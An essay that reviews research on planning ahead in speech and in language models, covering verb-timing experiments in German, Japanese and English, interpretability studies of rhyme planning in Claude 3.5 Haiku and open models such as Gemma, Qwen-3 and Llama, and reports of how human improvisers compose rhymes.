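In "an accountant" and "het groene huis", a word's form depends on a noun one or two words later. Nouns can depend on a verb that comes much later. In a German subordinate clause the verb follows the subject and the object, and in Japanese it normally comes at the end of the sentence, but it still determines which noun is the subject and which is the object. The subject of "give" is the giver, while the subject of "receive" is the recipient. "Replace" and "substitute" can describe the same exchange, but you replace butter with oil and substitute oil for butter. If speakers need the verb to assign these roles, as Bock and Levelt's theory holds, a Japanese speaker has to choose the verb before starting the sentence.

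Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998), in *Producing Simple Sentences*, contrast this view with one in which speakers build the structure directly from the message. Whoever acts becomes the subject, and the speaker finds the verb later. This would usually work, because verbs with similar meanings mostly need the same kinds of nouns. Occasionally, though, a speaker would get stuck. Someone who begins a German sentence with "der Film", in the subject form, can't go on to say that somebody wanted to see the film. Schriefers and colleagues suspect that some ordinary sentences contain a repair of this problem. In "Der Mann, den habe ich im Zug gesehen" ("the man, I saw him on the train"), the speaker starts with the subject form and then adds "den", the object form.

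There was some evidence that speakers do wait for the verb. In a 1983 Dutch study, Gerard Kempen and Pieter Huijbers found that people took about as long to start a two-word sentence as to name the action alone, whether the verb came first or second.

### No early verb in German

Schriefers and colleagues used the fact that German word order depends on how the sentence begins. Speakers heard the start of a sentence and completed it by describing a picture. After "on the next picture one sees how", the verb has to come last, as in "the man the door opens". After "and on the next picture", it has to come first, as in "opens the man the door". Speakers saw a distractor verb beside the picture and heard it over headphones at the same time. It was either related to the correct verb, as "close" is to "open", or unrelated. If speakers retrieve the verb before they start, the related distractor should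 delay them in both orders.

The table gives the average time to start speaking, in milliseconds, for 16 speakers.

| Sentence | Related distractor | Unrelated distractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb with an object, verb first | 994 | 920 | 74 |
| Verb with an object, verb last | 870 | 880 | −10 |
| Verb without an object, verb first | 897 | 899 | −2 |
| Verb without an object, verb last | 815 | 837 | −22 |

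Only the 74-millisecond effect in the first row was reliable. The researchers concluded that speakers do not have to choose the verb before they begin. People also did not seem to say the subject and then stop to think, because they paused mid-sentence about as often with the verb last (2.2% of trials) as with the verb first (2.4%).

The bottom half of the table weakens this result. With verbs such as "laugh", a related distractor caused no delay even when the verb came first and speakers must have retrieved it before they began to speak. We therefore can't conclude anything about planning from the lack of a delay in the last row. The remaining evidence comes from sentences with an object, all of which began with the person performing the action.

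### Early verbs in Japanese, but only before objects

In *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015) suspected that whether speakers plan the verb early depends on the kind of noun that comes first. Objects depend on verbs more closely than subjects do. For example, "devour" needs an object and "eat" does not, but an English sentence needs a subject whatever the verb. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" also fix the verb and object but let the subject vary.

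Japanese lets speakers leave out the subject, so a natural sentence can begin with an object. This let the researchers compare two-word object-verb sentences, such as "neko-o naderu" ("[someone] pets the cat"), with subject-verb ones, such as "inu-ga hoeru" ("the dog howls"). Twenty-four students described 24 pictures with a distractor verb printed on top, such as "rub" for "pet" or "cry" for "howl". In separate sessions, they named only the action or only the noun.

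When students named only the action, a related verb slowed them by 33 milliseconds for verbs like "pet" and 26 for verbs like "howl", so the distractors worked for both types of verb. When they named only the noun, the distractors had no reliable effect. In full sentences, the related verb delayed the start by 28 milliseconds when the sentence began with an object and by 2 when it began with a subject. This difference could explain the German result, since the German sentences began with subjects.

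The difference between the two sentence types just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .054), and a more cautious analysis gave p = .14. The related verbs also made starting times more variable, and this effect was reliably larger in sentences that began with an object. Momma and colleagues had reason to look at variability, because interference of this kind shows up mainly in people's slowest responses.

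They offer three explanations. Speakers may need the verb to choose the object marker "-o". Speakers may instead plan a whole phrase at a time, and a verb forms a phrase with its object but not with its subject. Or the action and the thing it affects may form a single unit in the message, before any grammar applies.

In contrast, one English study (Hwang and Kaiser, 2014) found that a related verb delayed ordinary sentences that begin with a subject. Momma and colleagues object that the related distractors were verbs while the unrelated ones were adjectives, and that people saw the related ones twice as often. In their own experiment, with matched distractors and 36 speakers, they did not find the delay.

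### Subjects that behave like objects

Some subjects name the thing affected by the event, like the doctor in "The doctor is floating". In "The doctor is sleeping", linguists treat the doctor as the one acting. Verbs like "float" are called unaccusative, and many linguists analyse their subjects as objects that have moved to the front. Both sentences have the same word order, so researchers can use English to test the effect of grammatical dependence while keeping word order constant.

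In *Unaccusativity in Sentence Production* (Momma, Slevc and Phillips, 2018), 24 English speakers described such pictures. A related distractor verb, such as "drown" for "float", delayed the start of the sentence by 78 milliseconds for verbs like "float" and by 5 for verbs like "sleep". With verbs like "sleep", speakers instead took 31 milliseconds longer to say the subject and "is", so they seem to have looked for "sleeping" while saying "doctor". In half of the pictures for verbs like "float", the subject was a lifeless object, which could have affected the results, but the pattern was similar in the pictures that showed the same people and animals for both kinds of verb.

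In *Beyond linear order*, Momma and Ferreira (2019) then moved the verb further from the subject noun. Speakers said sentences such as "The octopus below the spoon is boiling" or "The octopus below the spoon is swimming". If people retrieve words strictly in order, they must retrieve "spoon" before "boiling".

In the first experiment, with 60 students, the distractor appeared 150 milliseconds before the picture. A related verb such as "melt" delayed the word "octopus" by 72 milliseconds in the "boiling" sentences. In the "swimming" sentences, speakers were 26 milliseconds faster with a related verb, but not reliably. A distractor related to "spoon", such as "knife", had no reliable effect before "octopus" but slowed speakers by about 54 milliseconds later, as they said "below the". In the "boiling" sentences, people had apparently retrieved "boiling", the seventh word, before "spoon", the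 fifth. With 60 new students, a related verb delayed "octopus" by 81 milliseconds in the "boiling" sentences, while speakers were 14 milliseconds faster in the "swimming" sentences.

The delay depended on when the distractor verb appeared. It was weak or absent when the distractor appeared with the picture, and absent when the distractor appeared 300 milliseconds later. Momma and Ferreira explain that speakers had already retrieved "boiling" by then. This is plausible, since single-word naming is also sensitive to timing, but it also makes failing to find the effect weaker evidence against the theory.

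The short sentences "The octopus is boiling" and "The octopus is swimming" posed a more serious problem. A related verb delayed both, by an estimated 62 and 89 milliseconds, so people also retrieved "swimming" early. The researchers then made the task harder by telling speakers to stay silent whenever a row of x's replaced the distractor, as in the 2018 study. The estimated delay was 151 milliseconds for "boiling" and 66 for "swimming". Momma and Ferreira conclude that people can put off retrieving verbs like "swim" when they are busy or the verb is far away, but retrieve verbs like "boil" early even then.

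### Grammar or meaning

The thing affected by an event is usually also the grammatical object of the verb, so these results do not show which of the two matters. Momma and Yoshida (2023), in *Formulating multiple dependencies in sentence production*, separated them with questions that contain two verbs:

- Which computer did you test and repair?
- Which computer did you test before repairing?

In both sentences, the computer gets repaired. In the first, "which computer" has to be the object of both "test" and "repair", because "Which computer did you test and repair it?" is ungrammatical. In the second, "repairing" can have its own object ("before repairing it"), so many linguists think it is only indirectly connected to "which computer".

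Nobody has found a good way to elicit such questions with pictures, so 155 people recalled them from memory. They read each question one word at a time, then read a few verbs aloud. When one of these verbs turned red, they had to recite the question instead. The red verb was either related to the question's second verb, as "help" is to "repair", or unrelated. A related verb delayed the start of the "and" questions by 20 milliseconds but did not delay the start of the "before" questions (−3 milliseconds). In the "before" questions, it made speakers take 11 milliseconds longer to say "before".

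If meaning decided when people retrieve a verb, they should have retrieved it at the same point in both kinds of question. Momma and Yoshida report a similar contrast from an earlier experiment. In "The chef seems to be greeted by the ballerina", speakers retrieved "greeted" before they started speaking, but in "The chef wants to be greeted by the ballerina" they retrieved it later. The ballerina does the greeting in both sentences, but in the second the chef also does the wanting. Momma and Yoshida conclude that speakers tend to plan a verb before its underlying grammatical object, even if that object comes first in the sentence and the verb last.

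### How far the dependency account goes

Speakers can clearly break this pattern. Momma and Yoshida point out that you can name an object in front of you, "the computer", and then carry on with "fell from the table". "Fall" is a verb of the "boil" kind, so under this account you should have planned it before saying the noun. They suggest that speakers may have a second way of building sentences that doesn't require planning the verb first, which fits the data but makes the theory less definite. Or speakers may sometimes say a noun before fitting it into any sentence, which is hard to check because the noun sounds the same either way.

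Japanese speech errors also suggest that speakers can choose a noun's marker without consulting the verb. Noriko Iwasaki (2010) found that speakers occasionally put the object marker on the subject of a passive verb or a verb like "boil", apparently because they chose the marker from the noun's role in the event. In a collection of real Dutch sentences, a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another still affected the choice of structure when the verb came last, but less strongly. This suggests that Dutch speakers sometimes choose the verb early and sometimes late.

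The laboratory tasks probably make early planning easier than it is in conversation, because people studied the pictures and sentences beforehand and, in the recall task, already knew the whole question. The recall task was also hard enough that Momma and Yoshida had to discard 35% of the trials. Several of the effects are small, and most of the evidence comes from Momma and a few collaborators using variants of one method. Wheeldon and Konopka (2023) review the wider field in *Grammatical encoding for speech production* and report that researchers still disagree about whether words or syntax drive sentence planning.

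Still, the same contrast appeared in Japanese and English and in several kinds of sentence. This is fairly good evidence that people can retrieve a distant verb before the words in between, but weaker evidence that grammar forces them to.

### Predicting a verb and planning one

When a language model reaches the verb at the end of a Japanese sentence, every noun is already in the text, so it can choose a verb that fits them. *Predictability maximization and the origins of word order harmony* (2024) argues that a verb is most predictable when it comes last, because everything that could help predict it has already appeared. Verb-last order is dominant in about 71% of language families. Readers also use the earlier nouns to predict the verb, and any model trained to predict the next word should do the same.

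When the verb comes last, prediction is easy to mistake for planning. Suppose a model reads a Japanese text that someone else wrote, and a probe finds the verb "pet" in its activations at "neko-o" ("cat", with the object marker). The model has predicted a likely verb, but its prediction can't have influenced the word "cat", which the writer chose. "Pet" is also the next word here, so representing it doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning either. To show planning, a researcher has to study text that the model writes itself, find the verb represented before the object, and show that this representation helps cause both the verb and the form of the words leading up to it.

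Nobody seems to have tested this in German, Japanese or English. The nearest experiments are on "is" and "are", where the verb comes early and depends on a later number, the reverse of the German problem.

### An experiment on verb-last sentences

In a German subordinate clause, the form of an object's article can depend on a verb that comes later, much as the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. For example, "the man" is "dem Mann" (dative) if the verb is "helfen" (to help), but "den Mann" (accusative) if it is "retten" (to rescue).

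The researcher would write short German stories for about twenty pairs of verbs like these. In one story a man struggles with heavy boxes, and in another he falls into a river. Neither story would use the target verbs, and both would end with "Alle freuen sich, weil das Mädchen" ("Everyone is glad because the girl"). The model should continue the first with "dem Mann hilft" and the second with "den Mann rettet". A first test would count how often the article fits the verb the model then writes. Even a perfect score would not show that the model had planned the verb, because it could have learned that stories about heavy boxes tend to continue with "dem".

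The next step is to intervene at "Mädchen", before the article. The researcher could find a suitable direction in the activations with the two criteria that Nainani and colleagues apply to a feature. The feature must promote the later word when projected onto the model's vocabulary, and subtracting it at an early position before the model continues writing must change that word. The researcher would suppress the feature for "helfen" and boost the one for "retten".

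Two versions of the clause would separate forward from backward planning. In one, the researcher fixes the next word as a name, "Peter", which looks the same in both cases. If the verb still changes, the change can't have come from the article. In the other, the model writes the whole object itself. In a story about boxes, the possible results are:

| Verb after "Peter" | Article before "Mann" | Likely explanation |
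|---|---|---|
| Changes to "rettet" | Changes to "den" | Forward and backward planning |
| Changes to "rettet" | Stays "dem" | Forward planning only |
| Stays "hilft" | Changes to "den" | The intervention acts on case, not on a planned verb |
| Stays "hilft" | Stays "dem" | No plan that this intervention can reach |

The first row would need two more checks. The feature for "retten" might promote "den" directly, so the researcher would repeat the test with all other features frozen and see whether the article still changes as much. The feature might also represent rivers and danger in general. As a control, the researcher could boost a feature for water, which should affect the verb much less if the first feature represents rescuing.

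The experiment needs a model with good German, which may rule out Qwen-3. Even with good German, a null result in the smaller open models would not be surprising, because a model could look back at the boxes when it reaches the verb, as most of the models Ma and Rui tested do with the rhyme word.

The octopus sentences would allow a direct comparison with people. A researcher would ask the model to describe a scene in one sentence and let it write "The octopus below the spoon is boiling". The researcher would then rerun that sentence with the feature for "boil" suppressed at one position at a time, starting before "The". The number of words from the earliest position where this changes the final verb to the verb itself would estimate how far ahead the model planned it. Repeating this with "swimming" would show whether the model, like the speakers, tends to have "boiling" ready earlier. The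 prompt would have to describe the scene without naming either action, or the model could copy the verb from it.

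## How language models prepare a rhyme

In "an accountant", the planned word comes straight after the word whose form it determines. In a rhyming couplet, the word that must rhyme is usually six or more words away when the model finishes the first line, and the words in between have to lead up to it. The model can produce the same couplet in any of three ways. It might choose the rhyming word before it starts the second line, prepare only the sound and choose the word later, or write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and look back for the sound near the end.

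### "Rabbit" at the line break

The best evidence that a model can choose a rhyming word early comes from a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues traced the choice of "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

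According to the graph, features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the sounds a rhyme needs. At the line break, these sound features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". At the last position before the rhyme, the candidate-word features strengthen the features that make the model write "rabbit". Other features promote parts of a suitable word, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

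The same "rabbit" features appear in the graph for the word "like", where they promote a group of features that are usually active just before comparisons such as "like a". The planned word therefore helped cause a word three places before it, which is backward planning over a longer distance than in "an accountant".

Because a graph describes a substitute model, the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. They first kept the second line fixed except for its last word. They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "green" feature is active wherever the word "green" appears, even misspelled, so it isn't a special planning feature. It works as a plan only because it is active before the word is due.

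The researchers then let the model write the whole line again with "rabbit" suppressed. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

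Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, and the rest of each line still suited that word. This is strong evidence that activity at the line break can control both the last word and the words leading up to it. The exact success count is less certain. One of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues list for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word, and the count may be too high.

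The 70% figure also measures what happens when researchers insert a plan at the line break, not how often the model forms one there. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin (2026) writes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the study is hard to repeat exactly because it omits the steering strength and the baseline probabilities.

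Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as a small, cheap model and has released much stronger ones since. The result is best read as showing that a small language model can plan a rhyme word, not as a measure of what current models do.

### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Haiku's internals, so Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma2 and Gemma3 families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They used steering vectors, which require only a few example lines, because training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest open model takes days on an expensive processor.

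The researchers worked with ten rhyme families, which are sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring" in the -ing family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 of each family's lines to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. The vector from -ing to -ight is again 1.5 times the difference between the average activations for the two families.

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote 50 versions of the second line for each test line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

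Steering at the last word worked in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, except in the models that rhymed worst unaided. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Maar and colleagues take both effects as evidence of forward planning, but the effect at the last word is much weaker evidence. A model that chose the rhyme only at the end of the second line would still attend to that word. Replacing "wing" with "night" in the prompt would also change the rhyme, and that would not be evidence of planning. A line break has no sound of its own, so if changing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there and used it later.

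In the two Gemma models, the internal state at the line break seems to represent a rhyme sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "night" rather than "light", which rhymes with it. They could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than when they steered from one rhyme sound to another. They suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

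A feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active on the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. When the researchers steered the model at the first line break with the difference between this feature and one for words that rhyme with "deep", 832 of 1,000 second lines ended in the new rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't work in that model.

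The same multiplier can disturb two models by different amounts, so comparisons between models need some caution. Jacopin repeated part of the experiment and found that the steering vector had a length of 4.0 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering raised the rhyme rate in that Gemma model but lowered it in a Llama model. A weak response in one model may therefore partly reflect how the researchers steered it.

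### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether the words before a rhyme made it more likely. They took a second line that a model had written after a first line ending in "brick", such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model fill in the last word again. Without the first line, the model has no "brick" to rhyme with, so if it still tends to write an -ick word, the remaining words must make one more likely.

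Some lines will end in -ick by chance, so the researchers estimated a chance level from the other rhyme families. In an invented example, lines written to rhyme with -ick end in an -ick word 20% of the time after regeneration, and in a word from each of the other nine families 4% of the time on average. The chance level would be 4%, and the difference would count as evidence of backward planning. All the models tested scored above chance. After regeneration, lines written under steering also ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one.

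The test is a good idea, but a model could pass it without planning the rhyme. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same topic can easily end in "light" without any planning. Steering only partly solves this problem, because a vector averaged over many -ight lines may also encode some of their topic. The test also doesn't show when the rhyme began to affect the line. A model would pass even if it wrote most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then chose "in the" to prepare for "night".

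Maar and colleagues have a second measure that bears on timing. They ran the models over the unsteered lines with and without steering and compared the probabilities of the next token at every position. One of their statistics is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

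Suppose a model has only two options for the next word, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. Using natural logarithms, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or about 1.15. The researchers counted a position as strongly affected if its divergence was above 1. They also counted the positions where the most likely token changed. When they steered Gemma3 27B from an -ee rhyme to an -ight rhyme, the most likely token after "Now", the first word of one line, already changed from "it" to "all", although the divergence there was below 1.

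Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had more affected positions. The location of the first affected position in the line varied much less with model size. In models that already rhymed reliably, an earlier effect was not associated with better rhyming. In these models, some lines reached a suitable rhyme word before the line would naturally end.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

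Maar and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. Attention in a transformer consists of many units called heads, each with its own way of selecting which earlier tokens to draw information from. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, attended only to the last word of the first line and the line break.

The researchers steered the model at the line break and recorded the output of the two heads. They then ran the model without steering but replaced those heads' output with the recorded values. To measure the effect, they took the model's raw score (logit) for the first token of the steered ending and subtracted its score for the first token of the original ending. A positive difference means that the model is more likely to begin the steered ending than the original one.

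| First line ends in | Original ending | Steered ending | No steering | Full steering | Two heads replaced | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

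In the first row, steering raised the difference by 8.08, and the two heads alone raised it by 7.21, or 89% as much. In the last row, the heads moved the model most of the way toward the new ending, but it still slightly favored the original.

The two endings diverge between one and four words before the rhyme. "Every" comes just before "trick", while "where" comes four words before "sing". The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but the information they move has a significant effect only at certain positions, usually near the end. Later layers then turn it into predictions of particular words. This is backward planning over a short distance. The evidence comes from four couplets, and the researchers chose positions in them where steering had a large effect.

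Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to the last word of the first line, the line break after it, or both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked. It rhymed and planned well with either one available, though best with both. Although the model stores the rhyme at the line break, it can also get the rhyme from the last word.

### How Qwen-3 looks back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in the same Qwen-3 models they had tested on "a" and "an". They used 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by the 32-billion-parameter model, and had the smaller models complete them. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", while the 14-billion-parameter model (14B) wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and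 "page".

For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers built a graph to explain the rhyme word. One couplet from the 14B model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph shows little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, the model activates features that typically signal the approaching end of a line of poetry. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the features for "-ayed" are active. Similar features then become active in the second line and remain so until the model writes "laid".

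Interventions support this account. Near the start of the second line, the researchers multiplied the features for an approaching line end by five, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. Some models then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The researchers used only couplets that had rhymed, so rhyme accuracy started at 100%. When they reversed the same features, it fell below 20% in the larger models. Redirecting the five attention heads that these features affected most also reduced rhyming, but less.

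To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen then reversed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and strongly boosted those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate rate compared with their normal accuracy. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because an early representation causes a later word. The result meets their definition, but a model that simply looked up the sound when it needed it would behave the same way. The representation at the end of the first line specifies which sound must come later, not which word.

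To test backward planning, the researchers took the line that each model had written normally and the line it had written under steering, and removed the last word of both. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and let it complete both lines. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the normal one. It reached it equally often from both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling did, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

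### How far the two studies of Qwen-3 conflict

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in rhymes at every model size, while Hanna and Ameisen report very little in the same family of models. Differences between their tests explain much of this disagreement.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line, while the model fills in the last word | Removed | Present |
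| Steering, while the model fills in the last word | Off | On |
| Comparison | Other rhyme families | The same model's unsteered line |
| Steering method | Average difference at the best layer and position | Rhyme features at the end of the first line |
| First lines | Ten chosen rhyme families | Lines on 43 topics, with any rhyme |
| Result for Qwen-3 | Better than chance | No better than the unsteered line |

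The biggest difference between the two tests is whether the model can still get the rhyme from elsewhere. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering supplies the new sound, so a line that leads poorly to the rhyme may still end in it. As an invented example, suppose the steered line on its own leads to an -ight word 20% of the time and the original line 5% of the time. Removing the first line, as Maar and colleagues do, would show the full gap of 15 points. But if steering alone produced an -ight word in 40% of cases regardless of the line, and the line decided the rest, the rates would be 52% and 43%, a gap of 9 points. Stronger steering would shrink the gap further, so a real effect could look smaller in this test, though it would not disappear altogether.

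Hanna and Ameisen also ran their test without steering. Given the steered line, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% given the original line. That could mean the original line prepared for its rhyme better. But the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which inflates the nearly 100% figure. This comparison therefore doesn't settle the question either.

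The studies agree on most other points. In both, intervening at the end of the first line can change the rhyme in Qwen-3, and this works better in larger models. Both also show some preparation just before the rhyme. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". A plan that begins two words before the end would pass the regeneration test but leave most of the line unplanned. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the line the rhyme affects. On that question, Hanna and Ameisen's more cautious reading seems better supported for models up to 14 billion parameters.

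One experiment could better show how far ahead the model plans a rhyme. A researcher would take the steered Qwen-3 couplets, remove the first line of each, turn steering off, and have the model complete the second line with its last one, two or three words missing. If the new rhyme remained more likely than chance only when one or two words were missing, the model would have planned about one or two words ahead. The same lines without steering, matched for topic, would serve as the baseline.

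### Smaller models and improvised rhymes

Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma-2-2B answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted the later word, was needed for it, and, when subtracted early on, changed the next token and at least one token in between. No feature met these criteria at any point in the line. Among the roughly 26,000 features that together explain most of the prediction of "habit", those that promoted the word mattered only at the final step.

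One poem can't show that the model never plans a rhyme. The same model did meet the criteria on some programming problems, although it improvised some tokens within the same task. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting "1", the number that selects the second element, which the model would write several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed. On another problem, a feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the name of the list to be sorted.

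The criteria may also accept features that are not plans. An intervention that makes the model write a different program will usually remove the later word, whatever the feature represents. Nainani and colleagues exclude nonsensical outputs, but a sensible alternative program would still count. The "1" after the comma is the more convincing case, because a comma is only useful there if something follows it.

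Jacopin looked for Haiku's kind of line-break plan in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin cut four-line poems at the end of the third line, let the models write the fourth, and steered at the line break towards a word from another rhyme family. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was strong but short-lived. When the injected word was "around", 703 of 720 lines began with it, but few ended with a word from its rhyme family. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

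On the first measure, 38 lines ended in the injected rhyme family with steering, compared with 21 without it. This small apparent effect came from lines that repeated the injected word, and it reversed when Jacopin excluded them. Other studies that inject a word and then check whether it appears could have the same problem.

These features were perhaps the wrong ones to use, because Jacopin chose them by the words they promote, and such features are likely to act immediately. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced theirs back from a finished line. Jacopin therefore ran a test that needs no features, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. The test copied all activations at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The test could have detected an effect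 as small as 1.4% of lines.

The line breaks of the two poems differed, so they carried some information about the word before them, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it for the rhyme six words later. This result rules out a Haiku-style plan at the line break in this model more firmly than a failed search for features could. The test doesn't cover plans that the model might form later in the line, or other models.

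### Larger and newer models

Ma and Rui ran a similar test across a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They took two first lines with different rhymes, such as lines ending in "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other at a single token. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations at every layer. Each percentage is based on 100 lines.

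| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at its line break. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, but control shifted to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui redirected 57% of lines by changing only what these heads passed to the line break, close to the 63% they reached by replacing everything there in the best layer.

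In the largest Qwen and Llama models, copying at the line break had almost no effect, even though Ma and Rui's probes could detect the upcoming rhyme word there.

Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama-3 70B is larger than Gemma-3 27B and the smaller Gemma2 9B responded to steering at the line break. Differences in how the models split text may not explain it either. The Qwen and Llama tokenizers encode a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma's encodes them as two. But the example lines that Maar and colleagues print end without a comma, and their Qwen and Llama models still responded weakly at the line break. Gemma's training may matter more, but neither team tested this.

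For newer models, the evidence is more suggestive than causal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, and here the compressed form is text. The method is unsupervised, meaning that people don't have to label the activations first (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). When Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku, was completing a couplet, the text generated from its activations described a plan to end on "rabbit" before the model had written the word.

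Like a successful probe, such a description doesn't show that the plan caused the ending or shaped the words before it. The Haiku study used the same ending and had been public for over a year, so the couplet may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. It would be more informative to run Lindsey and colleagues' position test on new couplets, suppressing "rabbit" at one token at a time. Nobody seems to have published that test for a current frontier model.

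## How people prepare a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready at the line break, while most of the open models got the rhyme by attending to the first line. People report choosing the rhyme word first and writing towards it, starting a line and finding the rhyme on the way, or using stock phrases that already fit the metre. Almost all the evidence comes from poets and performers describing their own work, because hardly anyone has measured how people prepare rhymes.

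### Starting from the end

Sykäri (2017), in *Beginning from the End*, describes improvisers in Crete, Mallorca and Finland who mostly choose the end of a line before the words that lead up to it. A Cretan *mandinadha* is a couplet of two fifteen-syllable lines, with the main point in the second. Late one night, a tavern owner, Georgos Sifakis, wanted his guests to go home. In an improvised couplet, he called the night beautiful but asked who would manage to wake up at eight the next morning. The Greek lines end in *dayiandísi* ("be capable") and *ksipnísi* ("wake up"). Sykäri thinks Sifakis probably came up with "wake up" first, because it carried the message, and then found a rhyming verb to end the first line.

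In Mallorca, two improvisers take turns singing stanzas of about eight to twelve short lines at each other. Mateu Matas and Maribel Servera told Sykäri that they draft their last two lines while the opponent is finishing. The wording is still approximate, but the two rhyme words are fixed. They then make up the rest as they sing, so in an eight-line stanza they have to remember the ending through six other lines. Matas estimates that he forgets it about once in thirty turns. More often he drops it because he thinks of something better while singing.

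Basque improvisers usually think for around 30 seconds before they sing, according to The Economist's *Queen of the beat*. Once they have a metre and a melody, they compose the second-to-last line first, according to the Basque Government's *Bertsolarismo*.

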